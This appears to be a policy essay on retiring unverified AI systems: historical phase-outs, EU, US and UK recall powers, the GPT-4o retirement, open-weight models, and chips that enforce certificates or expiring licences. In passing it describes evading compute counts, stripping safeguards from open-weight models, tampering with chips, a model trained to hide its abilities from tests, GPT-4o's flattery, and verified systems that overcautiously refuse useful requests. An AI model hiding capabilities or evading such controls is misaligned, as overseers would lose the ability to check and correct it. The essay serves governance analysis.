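| US car exhaust: nitrogen oxides | December 1970 | 1976 models | From 1994 models | About 23 years |
| Train control on US railways | October 2008 | December 2015 | December 2020 | 12 years 2 months |
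| Single-hull tankers, worldwide | March 1992 | About 2026 | 2010, with exceptions | About 18 years |
| Single-hull tankers, US waters | August 1990 | – | January 2015 | 24 years 4 months |
| Older medical devices, EU | April 2017 | May 2024 | December 2028 (planned) | 11 years 8 months |
| Vulnerable cryptography, US government | May 2022 | – | End of 2035 (planned) | 13 years 7 months |
| Vulnerable cryptography, most important US civilian systems | June 2026 | – | End of 2031 (planned) | 5 years 6 months |
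| Vulnerable cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI | December 2026 | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 (planned) | Up to 7 months |

The table's dates for cars and medical devices cover only new sales, so old products remain in use for years afterwards, whereas the tanker dates cover actual use. A ban on selling unverified AI systems could therefore take full effect much sooner than a ban on running them.

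### What made some phase-outs faster

A ready substitute made the most difference, but there had to be enough of it. Naval architects knew how to design a double hull in 1990, but there were too few shipyards to replace the fleet quickly. European manufacturers could design better devices faster than notified bodies could assess them. CFC producers had an easier task because they could make many of the substitutes in chemical plants and sell them to existing customers. In AI, proof search is increasingly like replacing CFCs, because developers can do more of it by adding computing power. Reviewing specifications is more like assessing devices, and a deadline will slip if there are too few reviewers.

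Having few companies to regulate also helped. CFCs had millions of users but few producers, and once governments regulated the producers, CFCs became scarce and users had to switch. But having few companies isn't enough to make the change quick. Only 41 railways had to install train control, and they still took 12 years because they had to build a complicated system that worked across all their networks.

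Inspectors could easily see whether most companies had complied. A port official can check a tanker's hull, and the rail regulator could count miles of equipped track. Outdated encryption is much harder to find because it may be inside a supplier's software or a machine that nobody has inspected for years. This is one reason the federal agencies are behind on their inventories.

A fixed date was useful only if the government could tolerate the disruption of enforcing it. When the railways' deadline arrived, the government had to either extend it or stop much of the country's rail traffic. The car makers and European device manufacturers were in a similarly strong position, because all the firms in each industry were likely to miss the same deadline. The US tanker law gave vessels different dates according to their age, size and design, so each year's deadline affected only part of the fleet,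 and no group of owners could credibly threaten to halt the oil trade.

Staggered dates also let owners use old equipment for most of its normal life. Suppose a type of ship lasts 25 years, the fleet has equal numbers of every age, and nobody builds any more of them. After 20 years, only a fifth of the original fleet would still be within its normal life, so a ban then would force few owners to scrap a useful ship. After five years, four fifths would be. The longer schedule is much cheaper, but it exposes people to the danger for 15 more years.

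Accidents helped politicians act quickly but helped engineers much less. The railway law came within five weeks of the accident that prompted it, faster than any other law described here, but its deadline slipped by five years. The Erika and Prestige spills did shorten the tanker schedule, because double-hulled ships were already in service and the IMO only had to retire the older ones sooner. An AI disaster might similarly speed up the use of verified systems that already exist, but it would do less to speed up work on a general-purpose system that nobody knows how to verify.

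Six cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, and most of them are well known because they eventually succeeded. A list that included abandoned phase-outs would probably give longer times.

### Where AI differs

The biggest difference is that people can copy software at almost no cost, so a certified AI system would be much easier to distribute than new ships, although running all the copies would still take computing power. A company that serves a model from its own data centres can replace it for every customer on the same day.

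Commercial AI models also have short working lives. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after its release. If companies normally replace their models within two years, a rule with two years' notice would force few of them to retire a model early. By this measure, a commercial AI service should be far easier to phase out than a tanker, provided a certified replacement exists.

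But copying also makes old systems harder to eliminate. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. If a government persuades 99.9% of them to delete it, ten copies remain, and their owners can make another 10,000 in a few days. Removing 99.9% of the world's single-hull tankers would have almost eliminated the danger, because the remaining ships could spill only their own cargo and nobody could duplicate them. CFCs eventually leak away or break down, but model files don't wear out, so a ban on new sales will never use up the existing supply.

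The Montreal Protocol's trade rules would be hard to apply to AI model files. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of refrigerators, but a model can cross a border over an encrypted connection or on a small drive. A similar rule might work better for cloud services and the specialised chips that run the largest models, since both have identifiable suppliers. A smaller model on a privately owned computer would be much harder to reach.

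Users may also have good reasons to keep an unverified system. A double-hulled tanker carries the same oil as a single-hulled one, and most people noticed no difference when their refrigerator used a new chemical. But a verified AI system might refuse many useful requests because it can't prove they are safe, like the overcautious braking controller that had to allow for ice. People who kept the old system could then do things that law-abiding users could not, and this advantage would grow as more people complied.

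## Who can withdraw an AI system already in use?

People who prefer an old AI system will keep it unless someone has the power to take it away. Regulators in Europe and the United States can already order some AI systems withdrawn, but only when a company has broken a rule or a system has turned out to be dangerous. No law yet lets them act just because a system lacks a proof certificate. Phasing out unverified systems would therefore require new powers, or a new rule that regulators could enforce with their existing powers.

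### Orders under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawing a system, which stops it from reaching new customers, from recalling it. A recall applies to systems that customers already have, and means returning them to the developer, taking them out of service or disabling them.

Developers have to act first. A developer with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If it doesn't, national authorities can step in:

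1. An authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights checks whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company's response is inadequate, the authority can provisionally ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country.
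4. The authority tells the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure stands and the other countries must take similar steps.

An authority can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. If a car's certified braking controller had a valid proof but the roads were more slippery than its world model allowed, the authority could still order the developer to fix it.

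The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, moved some of this work from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot made by the company that trained its model. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and demand explanations of how a system works. They must give the company their preliminary findings before ruling against it, and they can accept binding promises instead of ruling. If the company ignores a ruling, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

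The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls this a "request", a developer that refuses risks a fine. Fines for these developers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

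A withdrawal under these powers would apply only in the EU, so the company could keep running the model elsewhere. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The biggest obstacle may be disruption, because thousands of companies can build products on one model and an order to withdraw it would affect all of them at once.

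### The EU's legacy clause

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin are exempt from these orders until their design changes significantly. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026. When the EU postponed the requirements, it also postponed the cut-off, by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and by two years for AI in regulated products.

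| What is already on the market | Cut-off date | What the developer or user must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As above | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
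| AI in the EU's large databases for borders, visas and criminal records | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The date for the EU's own databases comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated law. The Act's outright bans, such as the one on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, apply regardless of a system's age.

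The exemption also covers copies sold after the cut-off. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a whole type and model is exempt if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date. A developer with a single customer on 1 December 2027 could therefore keep selling the same recruitment software to new customers for years.

The clause also gives developers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Suppose applicants discover that hidden text in a CV fools the recruitment software. A small patch would probably not count as a significant change, but retraining the system might, and the developer would then have to meet every requirement, so it might choose not to fix the weakness. But many AI products depend on another company's general-purpose model. When that company retires the model, the developer has to rebuild the product on a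 new one, which could end its exemption well before any regulator acts.

On a plain reading, authorities can't use the Act to recall an exempt system, because the Act does not apply to its operators. The authorities would have to rely on another law, such as the EU's rules on data protection or product safety. If a future law required proof certificates but copied this clause, it would retire almost no systems at first, because nearly every system in use on its starting date would be unverified but exempt.

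### Deleting an algorithm

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to delete algorithms. It relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and usually reaches a settlement that becomes a binding order.

One of these companies was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on. But for most users it was on by default, and until April 2019 they could not switch it off. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, it had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and, within 90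 days, any models or algorithms it had developed with users' facial data.

The FTC had to show only that Everalbum had misled people to get the data, not that its models were dangerous. The agency's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a safety ruling, because the FTC said the company's face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It banned Rite Aid from using such technology for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

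The FTC could use the same power against a company that falsely advertised its AI as "provably safe". Using it against a company that openly admitted having no proof would be much harder, because there would be no deception and the FTC would instead need evidence that the system caused substantial harm.

### Recalling a driverless car

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can order a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect, and it treats driving software as part of the vehicle. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must report it within five working days and fix it for free. Most manufacturers recall their vehicles before NHTSA orders them to, often during an investigation. For software, a recall usually means installing a corrected version.

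On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the accident as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In early November it recalled the software in 950 cars. The corrected version would keep a car stationary after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that the old software could have caused a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

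California took the cars off its roads two weeks before the recall by suspending Cruise's permits. A recall requires someone to identify a defect, but a state that issues permits can stop a service while engineers are still working out what went wrong. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

Software recalls can be very fast. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers paying attention, and it sent the fix over the internet. But in April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the fix was good enough, partly because some updated cars had crashed and drivers could reverse part of the change. A regulator can learn within days how many cars have received an update, but it may need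 months of driving data to learn whether the update works.

### The power Britain lacks

Britain has no general power to stop an advanced AI system. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. It called on the government to close both of these gaps.

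The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. It is not a regulator, so if it judged a model unsafe and the developer disagreed, it could not make the developer act. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to have the final say on which risks society should accept. But most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China. Even with the final say, Britain could stop such a company from serving British customers but could not make it switch the model off.

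Some British regulators can stop particular uses of AI. In February 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. But this power comes from data protection law, so it would be of little use against a system that was dangerous for some other reason. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law in this area "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates it.

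On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out new principles for AI safety. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that many of them came from a report by the Commons committee he chairs. Such principles don't give anyone the power to stop a system until Parliament turns them into law.

### Permission that expires

Under all these powers, a system normally keeps running until an authority finds a problem, gathers evidence and acts. Under the fixed-term deployment that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a system instead stops or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Britain has a similar rule for cars, most of which must pass an annual inspection, the MOT, to use public roads once they are more than three years old.

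Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI systems and can investigate 50 a year. If it has to find a fault before it can act, the other 950 keep running unexamined. If permission expires every year, developers have to supply new evidence for all 1,000. But if the regulator has staff to review only 600 renewals, 400 systems must stop even if nothing is wrong with them. It would then face the same pressure to extend deadlines that the EU faced over medical devices.

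Proof certificates would make renewal quicker because a computer can recheck even a very long proof in minutes. Reviewers could then focus on whether the specification still suits the system's use and whether the world model still matches the system's surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a shorter period is easier to verify. If the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, as in the first section's example, the guarantee is about 37% over 1,000 steps but about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰) over 100 steps. Over ten consecutive 100-step periods, the guarantee falls to 37% again unless someone checks at each renewal that the world model is still right. An expiry date would therefore add almost no safety if a regulator renewed permission automatically.

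The EU AI Act already has a mild version of this rule. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the developer needs a new assessment to extend it. Few systems will need a certificate, because most developers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems.

A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can easily give it an expiry date, and an inspector can check that the company has done so. Enforcing an expiry date on someone else's computer is much harder, which is one reason for the interest in chips whose licences expire.

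### Stopping a system safely

Shutting a system down can itself be dangerous, so an expiry date or a recall order is safe only if a backup can take over. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car's backup has its own specification, which covers only the most important safety rules. Its world model also rests on weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so the backup should still work when the main system's assumptions have failed. There can be several levels of backup.

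The Cruise accident shows why the backup needs verification too. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response to a crash, and in most crashes it would have been. A proof that the manoeuvre was safe would have been useless in this case unless its world model allowed for a person under the car.

In other settings the harm builds up slowly. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 200 scans a day and has enough radiologists to read only 120. If a regulator switches the AI off overnight, the backlog grows by 80 scans a day and reaches 2,400 after 30 days. The hospital could avoid this by keeping more radiologists or a second certified system in reserve, but both cost money. Managers may cut them if the main system works well for years, so a regulator would need to inspect the backup as well as the main system.

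An expiry date at least gives the hospital time to prepare. An emergency recall leaves it with only whatever backup it already maintains, so regulators may hesitate to order a recall.

### How GPT-4o outlived its first retirement

OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o shows that users can delay a withdrawal even when one company controls every copy. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had built their work around the old model and others who had come to think of it as a friend or partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

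There were safety reasons to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model excessively flattering. In November 2025 users and bereaved families filed seven lawsuits alleging that the model had contributed to suicides and delusions.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how attached people were, because free users could not choose it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still a few hundred thousand people. Thousands of them signed petitions, but this time OpenAI kept to its date. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

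Users' dependence on GPT-4o delayed its retirement from ChatGPT by about six months. The second attempt to retire it probably went better because people had spent those months trying the newer models, whose personality OpenAI had meanwhile made easier to adjust. A regulator planning a phase-out could likewise let the certified system and the old one run side by side for a while. This would be harder than it was for OpenAI if the certified system refused requests that the old one had accepted. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, its most devoted users could have kept running it after either retirement date.

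### Why nobody can recall open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. The files run without contacting the developer, who usually doesn't know who has them. None of the EU's forms of recall works here, because users could send a file back and keep a copy, and the developer can't disable the model on their computers. Cancelling the licence wouldn't delete anything either, and many open models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable.

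In August 2024, Runway tried to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, by removing it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Other people soon posted copies on the same site.

Users can also alter the copies they have. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee reported on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as an American model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

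A power to halt deployment is of little use once a model's weights are public, so the Commons committee treated irreversible release as a separate problem. The authority has to decide before publication, when it has the least evidence about how people will use the model.

Certification would not remove this problem. Suppose a regulator certifies an open-weight system, and a year later someone finds a mistake in its world model. The regulator can cancel the certificate and the developer can publish a corrected version, but owners who don't install the new version can keep running the faulty one.

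### Rules on hosting, purchasing and business use

Governments can still make a banned open-weight model hard to use in public. Sharing sites can remove the files, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. This works best for the largest models. A trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes. It needs at least seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most users have to rent computing power from a company that the government can regulate. A seven-billion-parameter model stored the same way takes up 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

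A government can use its purchasing contracts to exclude products that contain a banned model, and a supplier that lies about this risks losing business and being prosecuted. A wider ban on commercial use would also affect companies that never sell to the government. Most banks and hospitals would obey it because they are audited and could lose their licences.

These rules could end most legitimate business use of a model within a few years, along with the risk of accidents from that use. But they would do little about crime. For example, a purchasing rule would not have affected whoever broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a freely available hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

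### Removing Chinese models from American companies

The House committees were studying a phase-out that the United States may soon attempt. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November on behalf of the Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino. Their investigation covered Chinese open-weight models used by Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

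Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the assistant built on them handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Bot Mutiny also reports that Airbnb had no contract with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. A ban on payments to Alibaba would therefore not affect Airbnb's assistant, and no supplier has a duty to recall the model.

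The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to find than the equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing where it came from. They write that replacing such models can take months of work.

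Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of 12 policy recommendations. They include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, an American programme to develop open-weight alternatives, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product. If every supplier kept such a list, a hospital could find out within hours whether any of its software contained a newly banned model. This depends on suppliers being honest, although an inspector with access to a model's weights can often tell which model it came from by comparing the two sets of weights.

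Smalley reports a warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison with Huawei probably exaggerates the cost for a company that knows what it is running, because replacing a model doesn't involve work on phone masts. To replace Qwen, Airbnb would have to customise another model, test it and switch over, and it could run both for a while in case of problems. The comparison is more convincing for a water company that bought a monitoring product from a supplier that had used another supplier's renamed model. Most of the cost would then come from finding the model, and the chairmen found that much of the use of Chinese models is already hard to track.

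The chairmen object to the Chinese models because of where they come from and how they behave, not because they lack proofs. Their plan would replace these models with American ones that are also unverified. But a government that wanted to phase out all unverified systems would need the same inventory and would have far more systems to find.

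## Could chips refuse to run uncertified systems?

Nobody can recall every copy of an AI model, but every copy needs a processor to run. Some researchers want chips to check AI systems for a certificate and run only those that have one. Controlling chips is more practical than tracking down copies of a model, because only a few companies design the most powerful AI chips and copying a chip requires a factory.

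Tegmark and Omohundro made chips that refuse to run uncertified systems the last step of their 2023 plan. They argue that if all powerful hardware were provably compliant, a criminal could still download an open-weight model but could not make it do anything the hardware's specification forbade.

### What a compliant chip would do

Designs differ, but a chip that enforced certificates would work roughly like this:

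1. The manufacturer stores two keys in a protected part of the chip. One is a secret key that belongs to that chip alone. The other is the public key of the certifying authority, which lets the chip recognise the authority's signature.
2. The owner loads an AI system with its certificate, which contains a short digital fingerprint of the system and the authority's signature.
3. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the system it has received and compares it with the one in the certificate. Changing a single number in the model would produce a different fingerprint.
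4. The chip checks the signature. If both checks succeed, it runs the system. Otherwise it refuses.
5. If an inspector asks what the chip has run, it sends a report signed with its secret key.
6. If sensors detect someone opening the casing, the chip erases its secret key. It can then no longer sign reports or decrypt models meant for it.

In a stricter version, the owner supplies a proof certificate and the chip runs a proof checker against a specification stored inside it. A thief who stole the authority's signing key could not then use it to approve an unsafe program. Signatures are more convenient, though, because an authority could do the long check once and sign the result, rather than have thousands of chips in a data centre repeat it.

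The certificate also has to cover the whole system. An ordinary computer sends an AI chip its work as a long series of small programs, many of which just multiply tables of numbers. Nearly all neural networks use the same few programs, so if an authority certified them one at a time, an owner could combine them to run any model.

### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro call the rules inside such hardware "provable contracts". A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction only when certain conditions hold. Provable contracts extend this idea to physical devices such as drones, robots and GPUs. Secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before the device can take it.

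A provable meta-contract limits how people may create or change other contracts. For example, a contract might allow a GPU to run only programs that two regulators have signed, and a meta-contract might require five votes out of seven to change that rule. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a hierarchy of these contracts with basic human values at the top, which would raise again all the difficulties of specifying safety for a society.

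They say that such hardware would make breaking a contract physically impossible, so nobody would need to rely on the fear of punishment. That is true only if the real chip matches its mathematical model. Their list of research challenges includes bounding the errors in such models and proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Until someone solves these problems, engineers can build hardware that checks certificates, but they cannot prove that it will always do so.

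### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025), which ARIA commissioned. Dalrymple came up with the original concept. Under this proposal, each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor called a guarantee processor. All instructions and data going in or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect them. Its design would be open for anyone to examine.

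The guarantee processor could simply report what the chips have done, so that their owner can prove it. It could instead enforce rules set by a government or group of governments, or a binding commitment, which is a rule that the owner chooses but cannot cancel for a fixed period. Two rival companies could each make such a commitment if the other did the same.

A guarantee processor could also help with recall by encrypting a model's parameters so that only certain other enclosed chips could decrypt them. Customers could then run the model privately on their own premises without being able to copy it elsewhere or remove its safeguards. If those chips also needed a current licence, an authority could withdraw the model later. This works only for models that have never left the protected chips, so it can't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

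### Licences that expire

A regulator might want to stop a chip long after its sale. For this, Petrie and colleagues propose an operating licence, a signed code that allows the chip to work for a limited time. The regulator stops the chip by not sending a new code. Sending a "stop" signal would be unreliable, because the owner controls the chip's connection to the outside world and could block the signal. The chip needs its own protected clock or a counter of the work it has done. Otherwise, its owner could set the date back.

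Shorter licences let the authority stop a chip sooner. If licences last 90 days and the authority decides to withdraw one at a random moment, the chip will keep running for 45 days on average. But shorter licences increase the risk that a fault at the authority will stop compliant chips. If chips receive a new 30-day licence every ten days, each always has at least 20 days left, so the authority can be out of action for that long before any chip stops.

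An expired licence doesn't have to stop a chip completely. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow certain work, such as running a model that an authority has approved as safe, or any calculation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous. They compare this to a bill of rights. But the authority could not reliably fix a mistake in the baseline later, because an owner who benefited from the mistake could refuse the update.

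*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing expiring licences separately from the full enclosure, because they could reduce some risks sooner.

### What a chip can check

Checking a signature takes a chip a tiny fraction of a second. Checking a location is also quick. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 750 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Its owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can never seem nearer than it is. This fails if someone has copied the chip's secret key to a computer near the server. Internet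 delays also make the method imprecise, so it usually shows only which country a chip is in.

Chips could also count the operations they perform. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, recording the number of operations used to produce them. If three groups of chips contribute 4 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ operations to training a model, the receipts add up to 9 × 10²⁴. The final receipt could show only that the total is below 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, without revealing how the developer trained the model.

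Developers could try to get around the count. They could use one model to write the training data for another, and the second model's receipts might leave out the computing that went into the first. Or they could train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues think the first problem is probably solvable. For the second, they suggest setting lower limits and asking developers to report what each model is for.

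A chip can't tell whether a program is safe. Petrie and colleagues point out that an AI searching for weaknesses in a computer system does the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. A chip could run safety tests during training and stop if a model failed, but a developer might train the model to hide its abilities from the tests. People or institutions therefore have to decide what is safe, and the hardware can only enforce their certificate. If they certify a faulty system, every compliant chip will run it.

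### Which parts exist

An iPhone already refuses to start an operating system that Apple has not signed, and banks keep cryptographic keys in security modules that erase the keys if someone opens the device. Nobody has yet combined these techniques into an AI chip that refuses to run uncertified systems.

| Part | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protected storage for secret keys | In products from Apple, Intel and others |
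| Signed reports about a chip's security settings | Available on some AI chips |
| Software that can indicate which country a chip is in | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025 |
| Compulsory tracking of exported AI chips | In a bill before the US Congress |
| Counting computing across thousands of chips | Design only |
| Operating licences that expire, for AI chips | Design only |
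| Tamper-proof enclosure that could resist a government | Design only |
| Proof that a chip will resist every physical attack | Unsolved research problem |

The bill began as the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It is meant to stop smuggling, which *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says is undermining US export controls. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that it would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031, not counting what companies would spend.

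The later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for AI chips exported for use in data centres. The mechanism could be a location check of the kind described above, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The department would not have to require a kill switch or a hardware change, and the amendment does not apply to chips in the United States. The department could add stronger mechanisms later, but the first might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passed.

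Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these deadlines are too long and that smugglers could prepare for "periodic" inspections, since these need not be a surprise. The second objection is right, though the department could fix the problem by choosing random dates.

In March 2026 the chipmakers' trade association called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

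On 8 December 2026, congressional leaders released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it within days. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. These licences are legal permissions, not codes that a chip would check. Tracking would help a regulator find the chips, but it would not stop them from running an unverified system.

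### How long would older chips matter?

A rule for new chips would not affect chips already in use. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity is C when the rule begins, it grows by a factor of g each year, and every new chip complies. After n years the total is C × gⁿ. The older chips provide C of that, or less if some have broken, so their share is at most 1/gⁿ.

If g is 2.3, the older chips' share after three years is at most 1/2.3³, or about 8%. This growth rate is close to the 2.25 times a year projected in the *Compute Forecast* that accompanied AI 2027, a scenario about the future of AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that capacity has grown faster since 2022, at about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the share is at most 1/3.3³, or 2.8%. The true rate could be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.1, which puts the limit between about 5.1% and 1.5%.

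Buyers also switch to new chips quickly. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue by January 2026. So a new security feature could reach most of the world's AI computing within a couple of years of becoming standard.

The result depends heavily on every new chip complying. If 10% of new capacity does not comply, the non-compliant share after three years is the 2.8% from older chips plus a tenth of the 97.2% that is new, or about 12.5%. The share never falls below 10%, however long the rule lasts.

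Even with perfect compliance, the older chips become more useful each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and lower prices, so the computing power needed has fallen more slowly. The table shows a hypothetical dangerous task that needs 27,000 older chips when the rule begins, assuming the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year.

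| Years after the rule begins | Older chips' maximum share of all AI computing | Older chips needed for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 27,000 |
| 1 | 30% | 9,000 |
| 2 | 9.2% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 333 |

After three years, a group with 1,000 older chips could do what only the owner of a very large data centre could do at the start. But the most powerful new systems would probably need far more computing than the older chips could supply. The rule could therefore keep control of the most advanced AI while losing control of any particular dangerous ability. Petrie and colleagues accept this limit and say governments would still need ordinary intelligence work to find terrorists who use smaller systems.

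### Physical tampering

A chip's owner can study it in private for as long as they like, and users have repeatedly found ways around the security of phones and games consoles. A government would have far more money and better laboratories than they do. Tegmark and Omohundro add that someone could plant a flaw during manufacture, so the factory and the supply chain need protection too.

Giving every chip its own secret key limits the damage from a break-in, because attackers have to break into each chip separately. If a specialist team needed ten days to break into each chip without triggering the alarm, 100 such teams would need 1,000 days to convert 10,000 chips, by which time the chips would be out of date. But this protection disappears if all the chips share a software flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely. Petrie and colleagues would supplement the enclosure with inspections, rewards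 for whistleblowers and conventional espionage.

A chip that destroys its own key is also easy for a saboteur to disable. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the alarm separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Someone with physical access could still trigger it, and a false alarm could disable a working chip in a hospital or a power station.

### Control and surveillance

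Whoever issues the licences could switch off the chips used by a company, a political opponent or another country's AI industry. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to divide that power among several governments.

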